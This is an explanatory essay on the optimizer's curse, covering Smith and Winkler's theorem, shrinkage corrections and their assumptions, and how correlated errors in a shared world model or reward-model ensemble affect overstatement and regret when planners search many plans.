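# Correlated errors in a shared world model and the limits of shrinkage and ensembles

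## What is the optimizer's curse, and what changes when one model scores every plan?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing for decision analysts, who estimate the value of options to help firms and public bodies choose, and thought the profession had not properly understood the effect. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value.

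A firm choosing one of ten projects might commission a study of each from a different team, each with its own data, and pick the project with the highest estimated value. Some teams will overestimate their project's value and others will underestimate it, but one team's error won't affect another team's estimate.

A planner generates plans and keeps those that score highest. Suppose it scores a million plans with one world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions and so gives each plan an estimated value. If the model has wrongly learned that a robot can take corners at full speed, it will give too high a score to every plan with a fast corner. Querying the model again returns the same score, and a search for high scores will favor plans with fast corners. Planners already work in roughly this way on a smaller scale. Bakshi and Bose (*Goodhart in the Planner*, 2026)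 studied robot controllers that draw 256 action sequences at each control step and score them all with one reward model, a learned stand-in for the true objective, trained on preferences between pairs of recorded movements.

### Values, estimates and errors

The true value of an alternative x is v(x), its estimate is V(x), and the error is e(x) = V(x) − v(x), so a positive error means that x is overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that explains Smith and Winkler's paper, describes the true value as the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, rather than the three months and $50,000 the actual analyst had. It differs from the eventual outcome because it averages over good and bad luck, so a dry well does not prove that the estimate for the oil field was wrong. Firms usually don't learn the true value of the project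 they chose, but researchers who test planners in simulation can run the chosen plan and measure what it brings.

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of error that in repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. Random error, or noise, averages out over enough repetitions, but systematic error, or bias, does not. An estimate is unbiased when its average over repetitions equals the true value.

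Whether an error counts as noise or as systematic depends on what one repeats. If the firm commissions a second, independent study of project four, the first team's slip shows up as noise. If someone queries a deterministic world model twice about the same plan, the two answers are identical, and by that test all of its error is systematic. Retraining the model on fresh data would change part of the error, but another part might stay, for instance because nobody ever recorded a robot taking a corner at speed. An easy way to repeat the training is to build an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task whose estimates the user combines, usually by averaging. Bakshi and Bose built theirs from five reward models that share a set of labels and differ in their random seeds, so comparing the five can reveal only the error that varies with the seed.

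*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows why the distinction matters in practice, using a simulation of refugee placement. Several countries use algorithms to assign refugees to cities where a model predicts they will find work. In the simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one, yet a published method that uses model predictions both to choose the assignment and to evaluate it reported employment gains of around 60%. The usual defence is to split the data, choosing with a model trained on one half and evaluating with a model trained on the other. This works if the errors are pure noise. The paper constructs examples in which it fails, because the models are too simple for the data or because regularization (deliberately damping estimates to prevent overfitting) biases them in regions with little data. The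 models in these examples still pass the checks an analyst would normally run, since they are accurate on held-out data and stable under retraining.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the estimates are unbiased, so that with the true values held fixed E[V(x)] = v(x) for every alternative. Let x\* be the alternative with the highest estimate. Its overstatement is the estimate minus the true value, and Smith and Winkler's theorem is that the expected overstatement is never negative:

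E[V(x\*) − v(x\*)] ≥ 0.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a very short proof. Let x° be the alternative with the highest true value. Then

V(x\*) − v(x\*) ≥ V(x\*) − v(x°) ≥ V(x°) − v(x°).

The first inequality holds because no alternative has a higher true value than x°, and the second because none has a higher estimate than x\*. The true values alone determine which alternative is x°, so its estimate is unbiased and the right-hand side averages to zero over the errors. But x\* depends on the estimates. An error that raises an alternative's estimate also makes that alternative more likely to be chosen, which causes the overstatement.

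The proof does not assume normal errors, equal variances or independence, and it assumes unbiasedness only for the estimate of the truly best alternative. If that estimate is too high by b on average, the expected overstatement is at least b. If it is too low on average, the lower bound is negative and there may be no curse.

So the theorem also applies to a shared world model, provided the same condition holds. The firm uses fresh studies for each decision, so over many decisions its average disappointment approaches the expected value. But developers may train a world model once and use it for every decision afterwards. Its errors are then a single draw, and they may not average out, even over many decisions.

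### How large the overstatement is

In the simplest case, n alternatives have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by the largest of the n errors, so the expected overstatement is the expected maximum of n draws from that distribution.

| Number of alternatives | Expected overstatement (standard deviations) | √(2 ln n) |
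|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 5.26 |

The first three values are from Smith and Winkler's paper, and the fourth is from the essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The last comes from the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives for n up to a hundred million. If the firm's ten projects are equally good and each study's error has a standard deviation of $1 million, the project with the highest estimate will fall short of that estimate by $1.54 million on average.

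The right-hand column gives the usual rule of thumb, which overestimates the expected maximum. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, quotes a fuller expansion, √(2 ln n) minus a correction of (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln n), where γ is about 0.577. For a million draws the correction is 0.38. It shrinks so slowly that the rule of thumb is noticeably too high for any number of plans a planner is likely to try.

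This growth is slow. A planner with a million plans has a hundred thousand times as many alternatives as the firm, but its expected overstatement is only about three times as large. If errors were like independent normal noise, searching more plans would be a fairly mild hazard. The same paper gives an upper limit of σ√(2 ln n) on the expected overstatement for any jointly normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation at most σ, whether or not they are independent. The limit does not apply if a world model's errors on the plans in question are non-normal or have a nonzero mean, and either is possible.

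Equal true values are the worst case for the firm, since no alternative stands out. If three alternatives are instead worth −1, 0 and 1, again with unit-normal errors, the firm picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected overstatement drops to 0.54. The overstatement is 0.21 when neighbouring values are 2 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader noticed a fault in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22, 0.05 and 0.00, which made the curse seem to fade much faster than it does. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reprint the wrong numbers.

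### Overstatement and regret

A chooser can lose in a second way, by picking the wrong alternative. Regret is the true value of the best available alternative minus the true value of the chosen one. (Usage varies: Ben-Haim uses "regret" for overstatement, and Smith and Winkler speak of "expected disappointment".)

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which overstatement and regret differ. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each has a label estimating how many. The first label is 50, which is exact. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. The box labeled 60 holds 45 coins, so its label overstates the contents by 15. The regret from choosing it is only 5 coins, because the best box holds 50.

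Adding 100 to every label raises the overstatement to 115 but leaves the regret at 5, because the order of the labels doesn't change. An error that is equal for all alternatives is an offset. Bakshi and Bose note that an offset doesn't change the weights their planner gives to proposals, so they measure only how the error varies between proposals. Regret can also occur without overstatement. If boxes holding 50 and 45 coins are labelled 40 and 42, the chooser takes the second box and finds three more coins than its label states, but still gets five fewer than the first box holds.

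*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) relates overstatement to regret through a third quantity, the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best alternative. Regret equals overstatement minus this quantity. In the coin example, regret is 15 − (60 − 50) = 5. The identity also explains the error in Smith and Winkler's 2006 table. For alternatives worth −1, 0 and 1, they first printed the overstatement as 0.22, which is the average of the third quantity. The corrected overstatement is 0.54, and the difference, 0.32, is the expected regret.

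The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses the same distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. He writes that the naive estimate is too optimistic, but the decisions themselves may be perfectly good. A remedy for one loss therefore need not help with the other. In simulated experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that picking the treatment with the higher raw average was the best policy for regret whenever the treatments differed. Cross-fitting, which chooses a treatment on one part of the data and estimates its effect on another, gave the least biased predictions of the winner's performance when the differences were small or moderate.

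Research on world models has examined both ranking errors and overstatement. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that the model ranks in the opposite order from the real environment. A constant offset cannot make a model exploitable in this sense, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured overstatement as the return the model predicted for each executed plan minus the return that followed. For plans ten steps long, it was between 2.05 and 2.19 for every planner tested, whether the planner improved its plans by following gradients or by random sampling. The paper attributes this overstatement to a value estimate fitted to lean high. Because the overstatement hardly varied with the search method, it looks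 more like a bias in the model than a result of selection, and by itself it does not show whether the planners chose badly.

### Two kinds of correlation

"Correlated errors" can mean two things, with different consequences. Correlation across plans, ρₐ, is how far one model's errors on different plans move together. Smith and Winkler mention several schemes for developing the same oil field, all valued with one estimate of the oil in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every scheme is overvalued. Correlation across models, ρₘ, is how far different models' errors on the same plan move together. Five reward models trained on the same labels will tend to share any consistent mistake by the labellers.

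The table shows an extreme case of each, with invented errors for three models and three plans.

| | High ρₐ: plan 1 | plan 2 | plan 3 | High ρₘ: plan 1 | plan 2 | plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| Model B | −2 | −2 | −2 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| Model C | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | −2 | −1 |

On the left, each model's error is the same for every plan, and these errors happen to cancel in the average. On the right, the models agree about every plan, so averaging them changes nothing. Real errors mix the two patterns, and we can't infer the correlation across models from a high correlation across plans, or vice versa. A single trained model's error on each plan is a fixed number, so correlation across plans is defined over the models that the same training procedure might have produced from other data or another seed.

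Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards a prior mean, and moves noisier estimates further. It usually treats the errors as independent noise of known variance, which is a reasonable approximation for ten separate studies. When one world model scores every plan, the errors share a source and recur at every query, and the search may select for them. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes how optimization tends to favour unfamiliar inputs on which a model is wrongly optimistic, and compares these inputs to adversarial examples, which cause image classifiers to fail. Which parts of the classical correction still apply here, and what has to replace the rest?

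## How does shrinkage correct the curse, and what does it take for granted?

A firm that commissions a study usually knows something about the project already, for instance that similar projects tend to be worth about $10 million and rarely more than $12 million. Shrinkage combines that knowledge with the study's estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's advice to treat the estimate as noisy evidence, update a prior by Bayes' rule, and choose the alternative with the highest posterior mean, which is its expected value given the estimate.

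### The rule

Suppose that the true values of such projects follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². This is the prior. The study reports V = v + e, where the error e is normal with mean zero and variance σ² and doesn't depend on v. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v given the estimate is proportional to

exp[−(v − m)²/2τ² − (V − v)²/2σ²].

This is again a normal density, so its mean lies at its peak, where (v − m)/τ² = (V − v)/σ². Solving for v gives the posterior mean:

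v̂ = m + w(V − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The estimates have a total variance of τ² + σ², so w is the share of that variance that comes from real differences in value. w is close to one for precise studies and close to zero for noisy ones.

If the firm's prior has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $1 million, and each study's error also has a standard deviation of $1 million, then w is one half. An estimate of $13 million becomes $11.5 million, and $12 million becomes $11 million. Because the error variance is the same for all ten projects, shrinkage halves each estimate's distance from $10 million and does not change their order. The firm picks the same project but expects less from it. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is $12.18 million and the project with that estimate is worth $11.09 million, which is also the average of its posterior mean.

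### Why the expected disappointment disappears

The optimizer's curse theorem holds the true values fixed and averages over the errors. A decision-maker is in the opposite position, knowing the estimates but not the values. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Given all the estimates, the expected value of each alternative is its posterior mean, by definition. The estimates also settle which alternative has the highest posterior mean, so learning that the firm chose it adds no information. Writing x† for that alternative,

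E[v(x†) − v̂(x†) | all estimates] = 0.

Since this holds for every possible set of estimates, it holds on average. It would also hold for a firm that always picked the second-highest estimate.

After shrinkage, the estimates are no longer right on average for each project. A project worth $12 million gets an average forecast of $11 million, and one worth $8 million gets $9 million. These errors cancel only across many projects whose true values follow the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use two hypothetical cases from product testing to show when shrinkage is enough. If a company tests many different changes and launches the successful ones, the ordinary posterior needs no further correction for the selection. If it tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests, the posterior does need correcting,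 because the true value is the same each time and only the errors vary.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

When error variances are unequal, shrinkage can change which option ranks first. In the coin-box example from the previous section, one box has an exact label of 50, and the highest of the nine noisy labels is 60. Each noisy label's error is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, which has a variance of 66.5. Suppose the chooser thinks that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the chooser treats the errors as roughly normal, w is 25/(25 + 66.5) = 0.27 for the box labeled 60, and its posterior mean is 45 + 0.27 × 15 = 49.1. The exact box is worth 50, so the chooser should take it.

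This depends on the prior. If its standard deviation is 6 instead of 5, the noisy box's estimate becomes 50.3 and it ranks first. The ranking changes at 5.8, and few people could say whether their uncertainty about a row of boxes is above or below that.

### What each step assumes

| Assumption | Where the argument uses it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The errors are unbiased | Bayes' rule treats V as centred on v | A constant bias b raises every forecast by w × b |
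| The error variance of each alternative is known | It sets w | The forecast shrinks too little or too much, and the order may be wrong if some variances are further off than others |
| Values and errors are independent across alternatives | Each posterior mean uses only that alternative's own estimate | The other estimates contain information that the rule ignores, and a full covariance matrix has to replace w |
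| The prior is correct | It supplies m and τ², and the zero average runs over values that follow it | The average disappointment need not be zero |
| The errors had no part in generating the alternatives | One prior and one error distribution describe everything on the list | The listed alternatives have errors that are positive on average |

The rule has its simple form because the distributions are normal, but the argument about disappointment holds for any prior and error distribution if both are correct.

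The last assumption is easy to overlook because the correction does handle selection from a fixed list. But suppose a contractor discovers that the firm's costing spreadsheet leaves out the cost of tunnels, and proposes a project that is nearly all tunnel. The spreadsheet values it at $13 million, and the rule reduces this to $11.5 million, as it would for any other project with that estimate. But the estimate is high because the tunnel costs are missing, so it is hardly evidence of the project's value. A planner that searches a world model for high scores may exploit the model's errors in the same way, without anyone intending it.

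Selection on information outside the analysis can also push a forecast the other way. In a longer paper with the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) simulated a company that launches a change only if it does well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, while the analyst looks only at revenue. When the true effects on the two measures were strongly correlated, ordinary shrinkage reduced the revenue estimates far too much. The analyst had ignored the good results on clicks, which were evidence of a good effect on revenue.

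### Estimating the prior from the alternatives

A firm without a prior can estimate one from the alternatives, using a hierarchical model that treats their true values as draws from a common distribution with unknown mean and variance. The average of the estimates serves as m. Their variance should be about τ² + σ², so subtracting the error variance σ² gives an estimate of τ².

The nine noisy labels in the coin example are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Their mean is 48.6 and their variance is 71.5. Subtracting 66.5 leaves 5.0 for real differences between the boxes, so w is 0.07 and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4. The exact box wins again, this time without anyone supplying a prior, but only narrowly. (The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine noisy boxes, so the true τ² was zero.) If the variance of the labels had been 77, with the same mean and top label, the noisy box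 would have won. The variance of nine such labels can easily differ by 30 from one set of dice rolls to the next.

Berman and colleagues, who tested a version of this method, note the same weakness when there are few alternatives. With two treatments, the estimate of τ² is zero whenever the squared difference between the averages is smaller than noise alone would produce. Both treatments then shrink to the same value, so the posterior means give no reason to prefer either. The method can also undervalue an alternative that is far better than the rest by pulling its estimate towards theirs.

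Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version also puts a prior on the mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that each estimate then moves towards a blend of that prior's mean and the average of the estimates. Gelman and two colleagues, independently of Smith and Winkler, applied hierarchical Bayes to decision trees in 2007. Each of the many two-way choices in such a tree adds a little overstatement to the value of the whole tree.

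Estimating the prior in this way does not remove an offset that all the studies share. If every study overstates by $2 million, the average of the estimates is $2 million too high, and shrinking towards it leaves the whole $2 million in the forecast. A prior mean from outside the studies would have removed part of it.

### Understating the error variance

The table covers a case where the analyst assumes the error variance is a quarter of its true value. It gives averages for the alternative with the highest estimate out of ten, measured from the prior mean, with a prior variance of 1.

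| True error variance | Correct w | w used | Raw estimate | Forecast | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.44 | 1.72 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 6.34 | 1.27 | 0.37 |

In the first row, shrinkage reduces the overstatement from 1.09 to 0.65, so 60% of it remains. In the last row, shrinkage removes most of the overstatement, but the forecast is still more than three times the true value.

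The result is worse if the analyst also estimates the prior from the alternatives, because the analyst then mistakes unrecognized noise for real differences in value. The correction removes a fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the distance from the mean. The analyst gets the denominator right, because it is the observed spread, but uses a numerator that is four times too small. With enough alternatives to measure the spread well, three quarters of the overstatement therefore remains, whatever the ratio of noise to signal.

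Even a reasonably careful analyst can underestimate error variance by a factor of four. The analyst might measure noise by having several teams repeat a study with the same costing spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet's mistakes account for three quarters of the error variance, the variation among the teams' results reflects only the remaining quarter.

If all alternatives have the same error variance and the analyst understates it by the same amount for each, their ranking stays the same. In the coin example, understating the dice variance does change the ranking. With a prior mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 5, a chooser who puts that variance at 16.6 values the noisy box at 54 and takes it.

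### Hybrid shrinkage

With a fixed prior variance, shrinkage is proportional to an estimate's distance from the prior mean, so the estimate for an outstanding success shrinks most. This is a mistake if true effects have heavy tails, meaning that very large effects are more common than under a normal distribution. Mudd and colleagues therefore give each experiment its own prior variance. They set the prior mean to zero, estimate τ² from past experiments, and then replace τ² in the formula for w with (V² + τ²)/4, so that a larger estimate gets a wider prior.

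When τ² and σ² both equal 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate. Hybrid shrinkage cuts an estimate of 1 further, to 0.33, but reduces 4 only to 3.2 and 10 only to 9.6. For these variances, its correction never exceeds 0.9 and approaches zero as estimates become more extreme.

In simulations by Mudd and colleagues (2025), ordinary shrinkage was the best method when the prior was right. It got worse as the true mean moved away from the assumed value of zero, and under the heaviest tails it did worse than no correction. Hybrid shrinkage performed better in both cases. They also compared the methods on 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. Measured against the repeat results, ordinary shrinkage reduced the mean absolute error of the raw estimates by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%. Nominal 90% intervals had 91% or 92% coverage under all three methods.

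The hybrid rule is safer against a wrong prior because it relies more on the error model. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 can hardly be noise, so it makes sense to believe it. Randomized experiments with many users come close to meeting this condition. But if errors have heavy tails, as when a costing spreadsheet omits the tunnels, the largest estimates may contain the largest errors, and the hybrid rule would barely shrink those estimates.

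### What the correction is for

Berman and colleagues compared shrinkage with other corrections in a simulation calibrated to Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, where 82% of the treatments had no effect. Shrinkage gave the lowest mean squared error when there were few treatments. With more treatments, bootstrap corrections, which estimate the overstatement by resampling the data, had lower error than shrinkage. Their two-treatment findings largely held. Cross-fitting still had the lowest bias when there were few treatments, and picking the treatment with the highest raw average still gave the lowest regret.

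As the formula implies, shrinkage cannot improve the choice when groups are of equal size, because the error variances are nearly equal and shrinkage keeps the treatments in the same order. Splitting the data makes the choice worse, because it leaves fewer observations for choosing. With 20 people per treatment and a true difference of half a standard deviation, a formula in the same paper gives an expected regret of 0.028 standard deviations when choosing on all the data and 0.066 when choosing on half of it. A firm gains nothing from shrinkage if its studies are equally reliable and it only wants to pick the best project. Shrinkage does help if the firm has to set a budget, compare the winner with an outside option, or choose between a project backed by a careful study and one backed by a rough study.

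### Is the correction usable?

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith, who had worked on cost-effectiveness models at the charity recommender GiveWell, grants that the method may be excellent for organizations with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes. Few philanthropic programs have such records. GiveWell's case for deworming rested on follow-ups to a single study, from a place where infections were much heavier than is typical today.

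The essay calls the method a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. The method is simple once one has the prior, but finding the prior is hard. Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities does not help, because ignorance is not a probability distribution. Christian Smith also rejects priors that rest on intuition. Asked for the chance that whole-brain emulation arrives in one's lifetime, a person might say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000. Ben-Haim likewise asks where the method's probability distributions come from.

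A Bayesian can reply that declining to shrink is also a choice of prior. As τ² grows without limit, w approaches one, so taking an estimate at face value amounts to assuming that all values, however large, were equally plausible beforehand. Nobody believes this about the value of charities or oil fields. Christian Smith doesn't recommend taking estimates at face value either, and suggests favouring options that look good under several different models. But picking the option that passes the most models is again selecting a maximum, and some options will pass by luck.

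Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most, relative to its error scale, before its value falls below that minimum. This still requires an error scale for each option, and the choice can change with the minimum.

The Bayesian reply is stronger for forecasts than for choices. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people's priors are generally wider than the true distribution, so some of the bias remains after the correction. But if the prior mean and the error variance are right, a prior that is too wide still moves the forecast in the right direction and never too far. The ranking of the alternatives is more sensitive to the prior, as the coin boxes show, though a chooser there with a prior standard deviation of 5 expects to lose less than one coin by taking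 the other box. But when reasonable priors differ by a factor of a hundred, as in Christian Smith's example, each person may think that the other's choice is a disaster.

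## Do correlated errors make the curse worse or better?

In their original paper, Smith and Winkler pointed out that estimates often share an input. Several strategies for one research project may all rely on the same guess about whether the technology will work, just as schemes for one oil field rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. They expected positive correlation between the errors to reduce the average disappointment and negative correlation to increase it.

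Their example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has two alternatives of equal true value. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say $1 million, and the chooser takes the alternative with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time and too low the other 25%, when both estimates are low, so the average overstatement is $0.5 million. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. If the errors are perfectly negatively correlated, one estimate is always too high, so the chosen estimate overstates the value by $1 million every time.

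### Equal correlation

Suppose that every pair of alternatives has the same error correlation ρₐ. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, we can write the error of alternative i as

e(xᵢ) = σ[√ρₐ · z₀ + √(1 − ρₐ) · zᵢ],

where z₀ and all the zᵢ are independent standard normal draws. The first term is an offset, so it doesn't affect the choice, and it averages to zero over repeated draws. If the true values are equal, the winner is the alternative with the largest zᵢ, and the expected overstatement is √(1 − ρₐ) times what it would be with independent errors. For ten alternatives and a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.447 × 1.54 = 0.69 standard deviations.

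When the true values differ, correlation also improves the choice. For three alternatives worth −1, 0 and 1, independent unit-normal errors led to the best alternative being chosen 73% of the time, with an expected overstatement of 0.54. A correlation of 0.75 halves the spread of the errors between alternatives, which has the same effect on the choice as doubling the gaps between the true values. Based on Smith and Winkler's corrected table, the success rate rises to 92% and the overstatement falls to about 0.11.

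### Offsets

An offset is harmless only if the chooser compares plans that share it. Smith and Winkler define the "value added" by an analysis as the estimated value of the chosen alternative minus that of a default. The offset cancels if the default is the firm's current project and the same team valued it on the same assumptions, but it remains in full if the default is to do nothing, which is worth zero whatever the team assumed. It also remains when plans are compared with a fixed safety threshold. If a planner rejects every route with a predicted clearance below 30 centimetres, and the model overstates every clearance by 20 centimetres, the model still ranks the routes correctly, but the planner will accept one with a true clearance of 10 centimetres.

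When a firm commissions a fresh study for each decision, the offsets average out over time, but a world model carries the same offset into every decision. With ten equally good plans and a correlation of 0.8, that offset has a standard deviation of 0.89σ, which is larger than the expected overstatement of 0.69σ. About one trained model in six would have an offset high enough to push its average overstatement above the 1.54σ expected with independent errors. Correlation therefore lowers the expected overstatement, but someone who relies on a single model risks a large error that repeats in every decision.

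Errors from a shared input can differ in size even when they are perfectly correlated. Suppose oil earns $10 a barrel. Scheme A recovers 30% of a field and costs $100 million, while scheme B recovers 40% and costs $185 million. The field holds 80 million barrels, so A is worth $140 million and B $135 million. But if the firm estimates 100 million barrels, A appears to be worth $200 million and B $215 million, so the firm picks B. The same mistake caused both errors, but B's is larger because B recovers more of the oil.

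### Shared test questions

In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured the effect of correlation when developers choose between versions of a language model. They ran a seven-billion-parameter model in eight configurations, varying the prompt and the randomness of the output, and treated each configuration's accuracy on a whole benchmark as its true value. They then simulated choosing the best configuration with a budget of 64 test questions. Either all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, or each answered eight questions of its own.

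On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge and reasoning benchmark, the winner's score exceeded the best true accuracy available by 3.09 percentage points with shared questions and by 18.87 with separate ones. Across all comparisons, including some with small image and medical classifiers, the overstatement was larger with separate test items by a median factor of 4.9.

Correlation explains only part of this, because sharing questions also gives each configuration eight times as many. On MMLU-Pro, the largest of the eight errors averaged 5.15 points with shared questions and 24.07 with separate ones, a ratio of 4.7. The larger samples account for a factor of √8, or 2.8. The formula above gives the remaining factor of about 1.7 when the correlation is roughly 0.6.

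The effect on regret was less consistent. Sharing questions cut regret from 2.54 to 0.44 points on MMLU-Pro, but regret was slightly lower with separate questions in six of the nine sets of candidates. Most of those six contained only very accurate candidates, which often tie on eight questions, so tie-breaking may explain the result.

The same paper also proves how large the expected overstatement can get for errors of any distribution. For ten alternatives with equal error variance σ², it can't exceed 2.12σ if the errors are independent, but it can reach 2.85σ if they are merely uncorrelated. In the extreme case, one alternative chosen at random gets an error of +9, the others get −1 each, and the same random offset, with a variance of 1, is added to all ten. Every pair of errors then has a correlation of zero, yet the chooser always picks the alternative with the +9 error. Jointly normal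 errors can't produce this result. With such errors and equally good alternatives, raising a correlation while holding the variances fixed never increases the expected overstatement.

### Shrinkage with a covariance matrix

The shrinkage rule for a single alternative extends to a list of them. Let V be the vector of estimates, m the vector of prior means, T the covariance matrix of the true values and Σ that of the errors. The posterior means are

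v̂ = m + T(T + Σ)⁻¹(V − m).

If both matrices are diagonal, this is the rule for independent alternatives. Otherwise each forecast also draws on the estimates of the other alternatives.

Suppose ten alternatives have independent true values, with a prior variance of 1, an error variance of 1 and an error correlation of 0.9. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) gives the algebra for splitting such a covariance matrix into a part for the group mean and a part for differences from it. The average of the ten errors has a variance of (1 + 9 × 0.9)/10 = 0.91, while the average of the ten true values has a variance of 0.1. The correct rule keeps 0.1/(0.1 + 0.91), or about 10%, of the group mean's deviation from the prior. Errors in the differences have a variance of 0.1, so the rule keeps 1/1.1, or 91%, of each alternative's distance from the group mean. A rule that assumes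 independent errors keeps 50% of both.

Suppose a firm's prior mean is $10 million, its ten estimates average $12 million, and the highest is $13 million. In millions, the correct forecast for the winner is 10 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.91 × 1, or $11.1 million, while the independence rule gives $11.5 million. If the estimates average $10 million and the highest is $11.5 million, the correct forecast is $11.4 million and the independence rule gives $10.75 million. Both rules rank the ten projects in the same order. But if the firm could instead invest in something worth $11.2 million for certain, the independence rule would give the wrong advice in both cases.

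All this assumes that the true values are independent. Projects that depend on the same oil price have correlated true values, so a high average estimate partly reflects high true values. Smith and Winkler found that positive correlation between true values makes the disappointment worse, because the alternatives are harder to tell apart. The table gives averages for ten alternatives with prior and error variances of 1, when the chooser takes the highest raw estimate.

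| Correlation of true values | Correlation of errors | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the independence rule happens to be exactly right. True values and errors have the same covariance matrix, so half of any deviation is real, whether it is in the group mean or in a difference. An analyst therefore has to know both the correlation among true values and the correlation among errors, and can't separate them using the estimates from a single decision.

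Estimating the prior from the alternatives can make matters much worse. In the example with independent true values and an error correlation of 0.9, the ten estimates have a variance of about 1.1 around their own average, because the shared offset moves them all equally. An analyst who subtracts the full error variance of 1 attributes only 0.1 to real differences. The resulting rule keeps 9% of the differences and all of the group mean's deviation, when it should keep 91% and 10%.

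Statisticians face this problem when they estimate many effects at once. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (2014) notes that existing correction methods assumed independent estimates, and that ignoring dependence can make the corrected effects inaccurate. Hawinkel (2025) shows that the observed distribution of standardized estimates is too narrow by an amount equal to their average correlation, and proposes widening it by that amount before shrinking the estimates.

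Even a weak correlation matters if there are many alternatives. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), a study of language models' mistakes, uses the fact that the largest eigenvalue of an equal-correlation matrix is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. This is 9.1 for ten alternatives with a correlation of 0.9, and about 11 for a thousand with a correlation of 0.01. The independence rule would misjudge the average of the thousand slightly more than the average of the ten, relative to each average's prior variance, though hardly anyone would notice a correlation of 0.01 between two plans. The study's test can detect correlations this weak because it pools many questions over repeated runs. Getting comparable data from a deterministic world model would require retraining it many times.

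### Error surfaces and the effective number of alternatives

The correlation between a learned model's errors on two plans varies from pair to pair. Two routes that differ by a few centimetres will have nearly the same error, but the errors for a route through a car park and one along a motorway may be almost unrelated. The error can be pictured as a surface over the space of plans, with hills where the model overrates plans and valleys where it underrates them. A common mathematical model of such a surface is a Gaussian random field, which *Fast estimation of the look-elsewhere effect using Gaussian random fields* (2023) defines as a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

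Suppose a million equally good plans fall into a thousand families, with identical errors within a family and independent errors between families. The expected overstatement is then about 3.2σ, the same as for a thousand independent alternatives, instead of the 4.9σ expected if all million errors were independent. The effective number of alternatives is the number of independent ones that would give the same expected overstatement, which here is a thousand. If the errors of every pair of plans had a correlation of 0.8 instead, the effective number would be only about 40.

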